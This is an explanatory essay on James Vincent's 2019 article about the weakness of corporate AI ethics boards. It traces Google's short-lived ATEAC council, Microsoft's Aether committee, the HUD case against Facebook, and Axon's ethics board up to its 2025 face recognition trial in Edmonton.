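# James Vincent's "The problem with AI ethics" and the collapse of Google's AI advisory council

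## Google's advisory council, 26 March to 4 April 2019

An AI ethics board is a group that a company sets up to review or advise on the ethics of its work in artificial intelligence (AI). Its members may be staff, outsiders or both. It is often only advisory, so the company may ignore its advice. Google announced a board of eight outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), on 26 March 2019. On 3 April, the journalist James Vincent used the council as the opening example in "The problem with AI ethics", an article for The Verge about the weakness of such boards. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

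Google formed the council partly because of an earlier staff protest, according to Kowitt's (2019) *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. Thousands of employees had objected to Google supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone images, which could have made drone strikes more accurate. Google then said that it would not renew the contract and released its AI Principles, a charter on acceptable uses of AI. The charter dates from 7 June 2018, according to Senator Markey's office (2025), which wrote to Google after the company revised it. Strategic Finance's *The “Don’t Be Evil” Company* lists weapons and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" among the uses Google ruled out in 2018, though Google itself decided what those norms required. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost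 your ethics council*, Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, complained that the means of enforcing the charter were ill-defined. He said people inside and outside the industry had told him that its wording was loose enough for Google to avoid any real sacrifice of growth.

### The council as designed

Five of the eight members were academics. Alessandro Acquisti studied the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon University, Bubacarr Bah was a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa, and De Kai worked on machine translation at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Joanna Bryson, of the University of Bath, had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996. Luciano Floridi was a philosopher of information at Oxford. The other three came from public life and business: William Burns, a former US deputy secretary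 of state who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington; and Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull. According to the longer biographies that Google (2019) released, Gibbens had managed engineering and logistics for the Air Force's Global Hawk drone.

According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council's members would serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. They would consider hard cases under Google's AI Principles, "like facial recognition and fairness in machine learning", and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Google did not commit to following the council's advice, or to explaining its reasons when it chose not to. Vox's *Google cancels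 AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) notes that the members would not have been paid.

More detail on the plan comes from a member who defended it. Bryson (2019), in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, recalled that the first meeting was to "stress test" a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. The company meant to give that a whole day, which she reckoned as at least a quarter of all the time it expected from the members. So the full commitment came to four days at most. She was also plain that Google never intended the council to have executive control, and she objected to the label "ethics board", since the point was to bring in many kinds of knowledge. (The label fits well enough in the sense used here. Google set the council up to advise on problems arising under what it called an ethical charter.)

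Google told Bryson that it had looked for knowledge it lacked in-house, a broad range of backgrounds, and members who would criticize bluntly but could also listen. The announcement did not mention these criteria. Google also did not tell the invitees early on who the other members would be. Floridi said that he had not known, and Bryson learned the names from an email that she did not get round to studying at the time.

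### Ten days

Google unveiled the council on Tuesday 26 March at a conference in San Francisco. Employees soon attacked the choice of James, the Heritage Foundation's president, on an internal message board, where one wrote that she did not deserve "a Google-legitimized platform". The foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for gay and transgender people. James had campaigned against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. She had said it would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role* quotes this remark with open hostility.

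Acquisti was the first to leave. On Saturday 30 March he wrote on Twitter that he had "declined the invitation", as quoted in TechSpot's *Google shuts down AI ethics council over public image concerns* (2019). He did not think the council was "the right forum" for his work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. He gave no other reason, then or later, and did not mention James.

On Monday 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter on Medium asking the company to remove James. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", pointed to her tweets, and accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" above the people she campaigned against. They also had an argument about AI, which one of the people who drafted the letter explained anonymously in MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The employee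 said that AI failures harm the groups that Heritage's policies already harm, and seldom harm rich white men in technology companies. Some systems, for instance, had misidentified transgender people. On this view, a council on fairness in AI should have put members of vulnerable groups at its centre, but Google had appointed one of their opponents.

The objection to Gibbens was different and drew less attention. Google had recently dropped Maven under pressure from its own staff, and was now taking ethics advice from a drone maker with a background in military drones. Some AI researchers also called for her removal, as Galang (2019) noted in *Google’s brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart*, a digest of Bloomberg's reporting. By 3 April, both women, two of the three on the council, faced petitions for their removal, the Vox journalist Piper (2019) reported in *Google’s brand-new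 AI ethics board is already falling apart*.

MIT Technology Review suggested that Google might have appointed James and Gibbens to placate critics on the right, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met President Trump at about the same time. The timing is the only evidence for that suggestion, though James did take her invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat conservatives fairly. Google did not reply when reporters from Fortune and The Verge asked for comment during the dispute.

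The remaining members had to explain themselves instead. Floridi wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice had been "a grave error", that he hoped she would resign, and that he had personally recommended her removal. But he stayed on the council, as did Bryson. According to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), Floridi thought the council was a good idea and was not convinced that "resigning before even trying" was right. He said resignation might become the only solution later if he failed to make any difference.

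On Thursday 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council because "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". The company said it would start over and find "different ways of getting outside opinions". It added the same statement to the top of its original announcement. The statement mentioned neither James nor the letter.

### How many people signed

Published figures for the letter's signatures range from "hundreds" to more than 2,500, mostly because people counted on different days and did not always separate Google employees from other signatories. MIT Technology Review gave the clearest early count, with 855 Google employees and 143 others (998 in all) at 5.30 pm Eastern time on 1 April. The Verge put the total at more than 1,700 by 3 April, without a breakdown. When Google dissolved the council the next day, the organisers claimed over 2,300 Google employees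 and over 300 supporters from industry, universities and civil society, a total of more than 2,600.

Later accounts tend to blur the distinction between employees and outside signatories. O'Brien and Lerman reported more than 2,400 employees in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, an Associated Press report of 7 April. James wrote of more than 2,500 signatures, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas later turned into 2,500 Google employees. A safe estimate is 2,300 to 2,500 employees, plus a few hundred outsiders. Google's witness before the Senate accepted 2,500 and called it about 2% of the workforce. That is a small share of the company, but a large number of people to sign a public complaint about their employer within four days.

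### Why Google ended it

The organisers of the letter immediately took credit on Twitter, writing "ATEAC is over, and we did this together". The order of events supports their account, and most of the press told the story the same way. But it doesn't explain why Google ended the whole council when they had asked it to remove one member. Bryson had been waiting to see whether Google would stand by a difficult choice or correct it. People had warned her that the company would "just bail", but she had not believed them.

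James agreed with the organisers about the cause of the council's collapse but otherwise disagreed with them. James (2019) accused Google of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob" in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, an op-ed that first ran in the Washington Post. She described herself as a 69-year-old black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. At twelve she had helped to integrate a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. Being called a bigot by Google employees reminded her of that. She argued that the other council members had lost the chance to question her about any tension they might see between her policy views and her acceptance of every person.

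She has a point that a chance for debate was missed, and both Floridi and Bryson had been ready to argue with her. But "mob" poorly describes a public letter that cited her own statements, which the op-ed does not address. Some of the opposition also came from within the council, as Floridi wanted her off it and had told Google so.

Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, gave the company's fullest explanation in July, when he testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Cruz. The official record of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019). Cruz suggested that Google had acted on the employees' petition. Bhatia denied it, saying that a number of members other than James had "decided to fall off the committee" and that the council was no longer viable. *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded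 Panel* (del Guidice, 2019) reports the exchange. It was published by the Daily Signal, then Heritage's own news site. The source is partisan, but Cruz attributes the same account to Bhatia in his written follow-up questions.

Acquisti, who withdrew on 30 March, is the only member publicly known to have left before the council was dissolved. O'Brien and Lerman, writing three days after the dissolution, still counted one departure. Futurism wrote that other panelists were starting to resign, but the public record does not support this. Floridi and Bryson had both said they were staying, and James was keen to serve.

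Google's written answer to the committee was more careful than Bhatia's spoken one. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, the company blamed "resignations or threats of resignations by individuals". Members may well have threatened privately to resign, and Floridi's public remark about resigning in the future comes close to a threat. Cruz had asked directly whether Bhatia meant Acquisti and Floridi, and whether Google had considered replacing anyone, including James. Google named nobody and did not answer the question about replacements.

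Even if several members were about to leave, that would hardly conflict with the other two explanations, because the obvious reason to leave was the row over James. Acquisti may have had a different reason. Cruz assumed he left because of James, but Acquisti never said so, and he withdrew two days before the letter appeared. Bhatia also had an interest in playing the petition down, since he was answering a chairman who held that Google silenced conservatives. Most likely, James's appointment set off a protest, the protest made membership uncomfortable for everyone else, and Google judged that it could neither keep her nor remove her without doing itself too much harm. Google may have hoped that scrapping the whole council would at least spare it the anger of conservatives, but the July hearing showed that it had not.

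Other critics blamed the council's design. Vox called a seat on it an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand Google's AI work in four meetings, let alone give useful guidance on it. Among the experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University faulted Google for announcing the members without its criteria for choosing them, and Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, faulted it for not telling the members about each other. Both mistakes plausibly contributed to the collapse, because they left Google with no public case for appointing James and gave her colleagues no chance to object beforehand. There is less reason to blame the council's lack of power, because the council never met and so never gave Google advice it could ignore.

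## What Vincent argued, and how good his evidence was

Vincent's article appeared a day before Google dissolved ATEAC, so the council's collapse was not part of his evidence. He opened with the council's design, the petition against Kay Coles James and Google's silence about both, then made a broader case against the ethics boards and charters of large technology companies. His points amount to four complaints: ethics boards lack power, are opaque, have no visible effect on what companies do, and help companies put off regulation.

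### The four complaints and the remedy

The complaint about regulation came mainly from Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. He told The Verge that the industry's enthusiasm for ethics was "ethics washing", meaning that companies used boards, charters or research on ethics to look responsible and put off regulation without changing their conduct. Wagner also supplied part of the complaint about power. He said that most ethics principles aren't binding, so a company can agree that an issue is important and then carry on as before.

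Wagner's own earlier paper, *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), is less one-sided than that. He takes the term from a talk by the internet law scholar Chris Marsden and applies it to politicians as much as companies. He argues that policy makers who can't or won't regulate turn to ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option. His longest example is the European Commission, which planned to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it could have called for the rights themselves to apply. He also gives six minimum tests for taking ethics work seriously, including regular outside participation, independent outside oversight, openness about the reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when an ethical commitment conflicts with the law. ATEAC would have partly met the first of these, but it had no power of oversight.

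After the dissolution, Wagner told O'Brien and Lerman that Google's decision reflected a wider public understanding that an ethics board needs a framework for accountability. Accountability here means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Wagner reads too much into the decision, because the petition was about Kay Coles James, and a more powerful council that included her would presumably have angered the signatories more.

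Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, said that universities and hospitals have over time developed review boards that serve the public interest, but nobody outside a technology company can see how it builds its board or whose interests the board represents. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary in London, had never revealed who sat on its board. Chowdhury also said of ATEAC, "This board cannot make changes, it can just make suggestions." She added that members couldn't discuss their work with the public, which is harder to reconcile with Google's plan to publish a summary of the discussions.

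Jack Poulson had resigned as a researcher at Google over its work on a censored search engine for China. He asked why technology companies "get to choose their own critics", but he also thought the row over the council was a distraction. Both American parties were worried about the power of these companies, and he feared that a polarised fight over ethics would make it harder to hold the companies to account. At the Senate hearing that July, Cruz treated the affair as bias against conservatives, which suggests that Poulson's fear was reasonable.

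Vincent cited New York University's AI Now Institute to support the complaint that ethics had no effect. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) described a "rush to adopt" ethical codes without the oversight to back them up.

Vincent did not want companies to abolish their boards. He wrote that discussing good practice makes people aware of flaws in algorithms, and that it would be foolish to shut out firms that employ so much of the expertise. But he didn't think boards could keep the public safe, and he took up government regulation, the remedy many of his experts favoured. Officials should first look for harms from AI that existing laws cover, and legislators should then fill the gaps. Chowdhury told him that American politicians were grappling with something far outside their experience, while the companies held most of the knowledge. Vincent saw that the companies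 might therefore shape their regulation much as they had shaped their boards, but he did not resolve this problem.

### Evidence about companies' conduct

Vincent was plainly right that ATEAC lacked power, since Google had set it up only to advise. To support his complaint that ethics had no effect, he needed evidence about how companies behaved, and his evidence was weaker than it looks.

Vincent's sources overlap. He cited the AI Now report and then a 2018 experiment on programmers, but Whittaker and colleagues had already relied on that experiment when they wrote in the report that ethical codes have little measurable effect. They had also quoted Wagner's chapter for their warning about regulation. But they still wanted companies to have ethics boards. They complained that Google had named none to oversee its AI Principles, and they listed external ethics advisory boards among the structures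 that AI companies needed, along with employee representatives on the board of directors and audits by outside experts. Google named a board three months later, but it had no oversight power.

Vincent's best example of bad conduct was Dragonfly, the Chinese search project over which Poulson resigned. Google's AI Principles ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of human rights, but Google kept working on Dragonfly after publishing them. By April 2019 Google said that the work had stopped, though some employees disagreed. Dragonfly is good evidence that a charter without enforcement may not restrain a company, but it isn't evidence about boards because ATEAC did not yet exist.

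IBM is a poor example. Vincent contrasted its public commitment to AI ethics, including a diverse dataset it made in 2018 to reduce racial bias in face recognition, with reports by The Intercept that police in the Philippines had used IBM's surveillance technology as recently as 2016. That use came two years before the dataset, so it isn't evidence that the dataset, or the thinking behind it, failed to change IBM's behaviour.

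### The experiment on programmers

The only controlled evidence in the article is the experiment reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half of each group only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them a short version of the code.

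Everyone then read 11 scenarios, which the researchers had adapted from programmers' questions on an online forum and from an earlier study of business students. In one, a developer could download company data to a personal drive to keep working at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner whenever it detected an inspection. Participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

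The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two conditions on any scenario, for students or for professionals. They acknowledge that a study of this size could miss a modest effect. On the scenario about collecting users' data, 52% of the students who saw the code picked the second option, compared with 35% of the other students. Among professionals, the figures were 59% and 46%. Those gaps may well be due to chance, but they show how large a difference the study could miss. In some other scenarios, there was almost no room for the code to improve answers. For instance, all but four of the 63 students chose to stay late at work rather than take the data home, and those four were split evenly between the two conditions.

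Both groups had also heard that ethics was important at the company, so the experiment tested what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics, not what happens without any appeal. Research in other fields is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code and two that found no effect, but Vincent mentioned none of these studies.

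The experiment is almost irrelevant as evidence about company boards. It measured what individuals said they would do in hypothetical cases after reading a professional association's code. A board's influence depends on which projects it sees, who has to listen to it and whether it can stop anything, and the experiment varied none of these. It is more relevant to ethics charters, since it gives some reason to doubt that handing engineers a list of principles will change much.

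In a side result that deserved more attention, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the scenarios had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. The students who knew the story may have differed in other ways, but McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases with visible consequences could teach more than a code of ethics does.

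### Microsoft's Aether committee

Microsoft was one of Vincent's main examples of opacity, but it fits the rest of his case less well. Its Aether committee (short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research") draws members from across the company and advises senior leaders. In April 2018 its chair, Eric Horvitz, told a conference in Pittsburgh that the committee "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", according to GeekWire. In other sales, Microsoft had limited use in the terms, for example by banning the use of its pattern recognition to identify faces. Horvitz did not name the customers or the applications, and when GeekWire asked for more detail, Microsoft sent a general statement about responsible AI.

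Vincent was right that nobody outside Microsoft could tell where it set its limits. But if Horvitz's account is true, an ethics board had cost the company significant sales, and so had affected its conduct. Vincent used the episode to support his complaint about opacity and didn't notice that it counted against his complaint about the boards' effect on conduct.

Horvitz had an obvious interest in making his committee sound strong. His account gained some support about two weeks after Vincent's article, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Stanford conference that the company had refused to sell facial-recognition software to two customers. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019) reports that one, a police agency, wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. Microsoft concluded that this would lead officers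 to detain innocent women and members of minorities more often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. The other customer wanted face recognition on cameras across the capital city of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rates as not free. Weiss (2019) noted that Microsoft did sell the technology to an American prison.

Voice of America's *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software* places the police agency in California and calls the refusal recent, so it was probably not one of the sales Horvitz had mentioned a year earlier. Smith's examples make it more believable that Microsoft turned down sales on ethical grounds, but they don't show that it did so because of Aether. Microsoft still would not name the customers.

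*Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's own website, gives more detail about the process. It dates the committee to 2016, two years earlier than Vincent did. In 2017 a working group proposed classifying a use of AI as "sensitive" if it had a significant probability of causing serious injury, damaging someone's legal position or life opportunities, or restricting human rights. A project that met any of these criteria went to a special review, and some reviews led Microsoft to decline a customer or limit what the customer could do. The hardest cases went on to the full committee and sometimes to senior leaders, often with several options and an assessment of each. In 2019 a new Office of Responsible AI took over the reviews, and Aether went back to advising on new problems.

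Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, treat refusing projects as one sign that an ethics office has real power. By that measure Aether had some power, and ATEAC, which they describe as peripheral to Google's work, would have had none. But Aether's decisions did not bind Microsoft. Aether's influence depended on leaders who were willing to listen and had helped create it, including Smith, its co-founder.

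### Regulation and the Facebook case

The complaint that boards help companies put off regulation is the hardest to test, because it is partly about motive. Vincent named no law that a board had delayed, and some companies were asking for rules. Smith used the same Stanford appearance to call for regulation of face recognition, warning of a "race to the bottom" without it. Vincent answered that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg also wanted regulation, but on Facebook's terms.

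Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what it intends. On their definition, a company is ethics washing if it advertises its ethics and doesn't act accordingly, whatever it hoped to gain. This makes the charge easier to prove, but it leaves out the part about regulation, which mattered most to Wagner. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told O'Brien and Lerman that companies' ethics efforts were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but that it was not yet clear whether companies would put them into practice.

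Vincent gave one example to support his own remedy, legislation, and he oversold it. "Legislation is proven to work, too," he wrote, citing the charge that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had brought against Facebook the week before, on 28 March 2019, for letting advertisers target housing ads by ethnicity. The charge was an allegation and had not yet proved that legislation works.

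The case took more than three years to resolve. In April 2019 Facebook chose to have it heard in federal court. That choice passed the case to the Department of Justice, which then negotiated with the company. On 21 June 2022 the department filed both a lawsuit against Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, and a settlement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* calls this the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing audience. It also agreed to build a system to narrow the gaps, by race, ethnicity and sex, between the audience an advertiser had chosen and the people who saw the ad. The second change went further than an earlier settlement with civil rights groups, which had not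 covered how Facebook delivered ads, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles Lawsuit over Discrimination in Housing Advertising Tool* (2022).

Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed but a trivial sum for the company. The oversight mattered more, because an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, would check whether the system met agreed targets. Meta had to supply the information needed for that, and a court would settle disputes over what it must disclose. The department's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse between June 2023 and October 2024. No one on ATEAC would have had anything like that access. The example therefore eventually supported Vincent's argument, although the case never went to trial and concerned housing, where a strong law against discrimination already existed.

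### Replies from Bryson and Bietti

Bryson wrote her defence of ATEAC after the council was dissolved and was answering its critics in general, but she also answered the complaint about power. She argued that if Google wanted outsiders to find faults in a draft policy, and never meant them to control the company, their lack of control was not a defect. She also thought that companies must obey the law when it comes but couldn't simply wait for it, because their internal policies help protect the public in the meantime.

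She had questions ready about the face recognition policy that the council was due to examine. She wanted to know whether it also covered software that can learn about people from their posture, their laughter or the way they use a pen on a tablet. She wrote that Google presumably still had its policy, but the council would no longer be there to test it. She believed that everyone would be less safe as a result, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council.

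That is a real loss, and the critics said little about it, but its size is hard to judge. Google could have shown the draft to other outsiders, and it could have ignored the council's findings if the council had met. Bryson trusted the company more than Vincent did. She told O'Brien and Lerman that she didn't think Google was "that stupid", meaning stupid enough to want a council only for show. She said such companies worry about liability and want to show that they have done their best. Her explanation also supports Vincent's argument, since companies fear liability only where the law can make them liable.

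In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies engage in ethics washing but warns against the opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics reduce ethics to boards and public relations and then dismiss it. She developed the argument in *Technology Ethics in Action*, a 2021 special issue by Green, McNealy and colleagues, where she objects to a sharp choice between ethics and law because people who write and interpret laws also have to make moral judgments. She argues that taking ethics seriously shows that self-regulation is not enough.

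Most of this does not apply to Vincent, who criticised institutions and not moral reasoning itself. The human rights expert Philip Alston, by contrast, joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti is, if anything, harsher about boards than Vincent was. She thinks a board will tend to adjust products within the existing business model as long as the company makes the final decision. It might ask for a face recognition system to make fewer errors on black faces, but it would not question whether the police should have the system at all. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pulled back from face recognition in June 2020, which she credits to the political pressure that followed George Floyd's death and not to the companies' internal ethics work. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Microsoft's president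 said the company would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Aether may have stopped individual sales before that, but Microsoft had not ruled out selling to the police.

### Proposals for a better board

In the days after the dissolution, MIT Technology Review asked about a dozen experts what Google should do next. Several proposals closely match Vincent's complaints. On power, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said that a board must have the authority to reject projects and should judge them by international human rights law. On opacity, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and state exactly what the board is for, so that the public can judge whether it works. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products, because companies develop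 AI so fast, and asked for advice that keeps pace with the engineers.

Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, explained why a power to refuse would be the hardest of these to get. He divided ethics work at a company into two jobs. The first is the daily work of finding and reducing harms, such as testing a system for bias, which companies are happy to do. The second is deciding whether a product should exist, which terrifies them. More meetings and published criteria would help with the first job, but only a power to refuse helps with the second. None of the experts said what would make a company honour a refusal that cost it a lot of money.

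The proposals also don't address Vincent's complaint that boards help to delay regulation. A stronger and more open board might even delay it more effectively, by giving legislators a better reason to leave the company alone. For this kind of reason, a few of the experts wanted to look beyond boards. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University pointed out that an ethics board is "nobody's day job" and preferred to give power to companies' opponents. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, had no advice for Google and told everyone else to phone their representatives and ask what they were doing to regulate AI.

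## Advisory boards and ethics teams after ATEAC, 2019 to 2026

When experts proposed better boards in MIT Technology Review in April 2019, Axon already had one with several of the features they wanted. Axon, an Arizona company, makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outsiders, whom it paid and allowed to publish their findings, though they could not veto a product. The board lasted four years, so it is a much better test than ATEAC of what outside advice can do.

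### How Axon's board worked

Axon wanted its ethics board to guide the company, not formally approve products, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The board's eleven members came from computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Each could take $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, which usually lasted two days. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board and prepare the report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

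In written commitments to the board, known as the operating principles, Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the members before launch, and to explain what its algorithms were for, what data had trained them and how people might misuse them. In return, members signed confidentiality agreements. They could talk about a product once it was public, but had to stay silent about any that Axon dropped. This makes the board's influence hard to measure, because outsiders might never hear of an idea it talked Axon out of early on.

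The membership of Axon's AI ethics board was controversial from the start. In April 2018 about 40 civil rights groups wrote to the board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical in all circumstances, and that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited had declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreements. The board admitted that it was not as diverse as it should be. Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* reported that it later gained three members with backgrounds in research, ethics and civil rights. All three resigned in 2022.

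### Face recognition in 2019

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. It concluded in June 2019 that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Face recognition was less accurate for women than for men, and less accurate for people of colour than for white people. The board wanted far greater accuracy, and equal accuracy across such groups, before Axon considered face recognition again. It also wanted evidence of a real benefit, and thought no place should adopt it without an open, democratic decision. The board left open whether face recognition on a body camera could ever be acceptable.

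Axon agreed not to sell cameras with face matching, which identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* attributed the decision to the board's recommendation.

The board probably influenced the decision, but Axon gave up less by following its advice than it might seem. The company had told the board that none of its staff were then working on face matching for a product. Camera batteries also could not support continuous scanning through a shift. Axon faced pressure from legislators too. On the day of the announcement, the ACLU of Northern California pointed out in *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* that California was considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras and Massachusetts was considering its own limits. Axon also kept studying the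 technology in the laboratory, though the board had asked it not to develop face matching products at all.

The board had other successes. Axon trained its employees on unconscious bias at the board's suggestion. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited their advice with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media, and with Axon's support for laws on licence plate readers. They were angry with the company by then and had little reason to flatter it, though they may have overrated their own influence. Their claims are specific, and they go well beyond anything ATEAC had time to do.

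### Tasers on drones

By 2022 the board had spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones. Axon proposed a pilot in which police would use such a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. In the spring the board voted 8–4 against it. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

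On 24 May a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. The drones would be kept on site, surrounded by cameras, and police would use them against a gunman. Smith compared them to fire sprinklers. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use and had warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance. "I begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan," Friedman recalled in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. He said the operating principles required Axon to consult the board first.

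Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". (The Associated Press later counted eight, but the statement has nine names.) Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had presumably supported it, and the dispute was about more than whether a drone should ever carry a Taser. The members said they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but they could not accept that it had rushed ahead with a far broader plan after they had urged it to wait.

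As the board broke up, Axon temporarily halted the drone programme. The former members finished a report anyway and published it in January 2023. They recommended that a human make every decision to use force, and that local lawmakers approve the drones before police used them. They also warned that operators who see people only as figures on a screen may use force more readily.

By April 2023 Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term aim, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. But in September it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale. The resignations may have slowed the project, though it was at an early stage and might have taken years anyway.

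In September 2022 Axon set up a new body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it. The council looks at a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. When The Markup investigated a year after the council was founded, Axon's website had no reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon had apparently removed the old board's reports. Axon would not let The Markup interview council members, and did not answer directly when asked whether the council was advising on armed drones. The company has since released a year-end report for 2023.

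Ryan Calo, a law professor who had resigned from the old board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". Vincent had reached much the same conclusion in 2019.

### The Edmonton trial and the Body 5

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. About 50 officers wore the cameras, which compared faces with two watch lists. One had 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or risk of escape, and the other had 724 people wanted on serious warrants. Officers on the street did not learn of any match, and trained colleagues reviewed the results later.

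Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" in principle but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the pilot as early field research and "not a launch". He argued that the technology had become much more accurate, that oversight rules were clearer, and that face recognition was already in use elsewhere. He presented the 2019 decision as Axon's own restraint and did not mention the board that had recommended it. He said Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council but did not say what those insights were.

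The 2019 board had objected to the technology as it then stood, so Axon did not simply break a permanent promise, and ignoring six years of improvement would have made little sense. But the board had also said what should change first, and the trial did badly by those standards. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. It published no evaluation showing how far the gap had narrowed, though Friedman thought it should have.

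The trial also lacked the open, democratic decision that the board had wanted. The Edmonton Police Commission, the force's civilian overseer, had reviewed the plan in September 2025 without objecting. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement. She said that the police needed to complete the review before they started and that "there is no exception in the act for pilots," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that the regulations required them to submit an assessment but not to wait for an answer.

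In April 2026, CBC News obtained internal records that identified the supplier of the face recognition software as Corsight AI, an Israeli company that Axon had declined to name. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week, and the police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. It is unclear whether they got the extension, though the R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026) says the trial finished at the end of 2025. The records also raised privacy concerns, including about wording that might let the police share sensitive data, as Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted.

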